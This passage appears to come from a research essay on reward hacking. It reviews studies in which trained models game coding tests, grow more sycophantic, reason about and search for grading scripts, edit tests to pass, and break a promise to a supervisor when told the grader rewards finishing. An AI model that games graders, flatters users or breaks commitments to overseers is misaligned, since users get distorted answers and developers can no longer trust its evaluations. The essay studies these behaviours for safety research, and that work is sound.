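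Newer work has found that gaming spreads between quite different tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a policy to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the reward favoured sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised gaming in code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Gaming a coding task and flattering a user have little in common on the surface, so a habit of writing in a particular form is a poor explanation. Either a general tendency to seek approval or a general loss of restraint would explain both results.

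In other studies, the learned cheating spread less widely. The models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) learned to cheat on a small coding task and then cheated on two other sets of programming problems, less often on the harder set. Since all three involve code, a habit of cheating on coding tasks could be enough to explain this. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-oss-20B in coding environments that it could game. On programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on larger software tasks with the same kind of contradiction, and on short text tasks that stated an exploitable grading rule. A policy that had learned to look for whatever the grader rewards should have exploited the stated rule more, although the model already gamed those text tasks often before training, which left less room for an increase.

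### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Some models reason explicitly about their graders. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examined o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Over this stage, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work might be scored or monitored, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. In one test about falsifying records, this kind of reasoning became more common while the total length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same. The model speculated in that test that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability", and that the scoring might look for certain keywords.

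That is a guess about a language-model judge and its possible biases, which is close to what the fifth premise describes. But the study counts such reasoning whether or not it is correct. The rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments also stayed very low during this stage.

The LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested whether the model follows a hint about what the grader rewards. The prompt asked for an odd or even number, but a hint elsewhere in it indicated that the grader rewarded the other kind. A late checkpoint (a saved version of the model from late in this stage) followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It sometimes did so even when it had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language, or when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning. The post cautions that such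 results are hard to interpret because the model considers many readings of the situation. Another post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions whether OpenAI's published transcripts show metagaming at all.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided relying on transcripts by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party preferred, not how a model should behave. The measure is:

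gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of GPT-oss-120B, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

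They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so the growth is unlikely to be only the result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it keep its promise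 more often when they said that the grader rewarded honesty.

This is the best evidence for the fifth premise. Both copies of the late checkpoint had been through the same reinforcement learning, so a fixed habit from that training cannot explain why they behaved so differently. The experiment shows that the model acts on a belief about its grader, but because the documents stated the grader's preference outright, it doesn't show that the model can work out the biases of an unfamiliar judge. It also covers only one training run, and the documents described an automatic code grader rather than a language-model judge of essays or advice.

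Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, increasingly reasoned about graders during training without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so it had been using that representation to earn reward.

Learning to cheat may strengthen the tendency to side with the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of GPT-oss-120B and Kimi K2.5 that passed coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of GPT-oss-120B and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version's gap was 15 points and the original's was 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so that habit alone cannot explain the difference. Ordinary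 training on code might have produced part of the increase, because Højmark and colleagues compared the cheating models with the originals, not with models that had done the same amount of training without cheating.

### Objections to the fifth premise

Training prompts seldom identify the judge, which is one objection to this argument, but a policy may have other ways to learn about its judge. The type of question may reveal the grader, for example if a developer uses answer keys for mathematics and rubrics for medical advice. In tests designed to study reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints also looked for the grader themselves, opening or searching for grading scripts in up to a third of samples. Models may also learn about judges from public research on judge biases. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on documents about what reward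 models prefer began to act on those preferences.

The objection still has some force, because if the type of question is the only cue, the policy needs only a habit for each type. To reward anything more, developers would need to grade the same kind of question with different judges and let the policy see which one was in use. A direct test would train a policy this way, using judges with known biases, and then describe an unfamiliar judge to it. No published experiment seems to have done this.

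A habit is also simpler to learn than a model of the judge. A policy that always adds a heading does not have to reason about anything, and once the habit earns most of the available reward, the policy has little to gain by adapting. The stray symbols that Lyu and colleagues studied and the remarks in Kenton and colleagues' runs both fit this account. This account is less convincing for a large model trained in many environments with different graders, because the model would need a separate habit for each, and a single strategy of finding out what the grader rewards could replace them all. Højmark and colleagues make this argument, and the growing gap in o3 supports it. Many of the policies in the judge-hacking experiments had only half a billion to 8 billion parameters and may have been unable to reason about a judge, so the habits they learned are weak evidence about what larger models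 would learn.

The last objection is that adapting to a rubric is often what the task requires. This is right. If a prompt says that graders value brevity, a policy that writes briefly is following instructions, so a change of style after a change of judge does not by itself show anything wrong. Tracking becomes a problem when the judge's preference conflicts with what the user or developer wants, which is why Højmark and colleagues set the two against each other. Such a conflict would arise, for example, if a user asked for a short answer and the policy padded it because it predicted that the judge would prefer more text. Training can also pull a policy away from its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely conceded and behaved like a version told to find fault.
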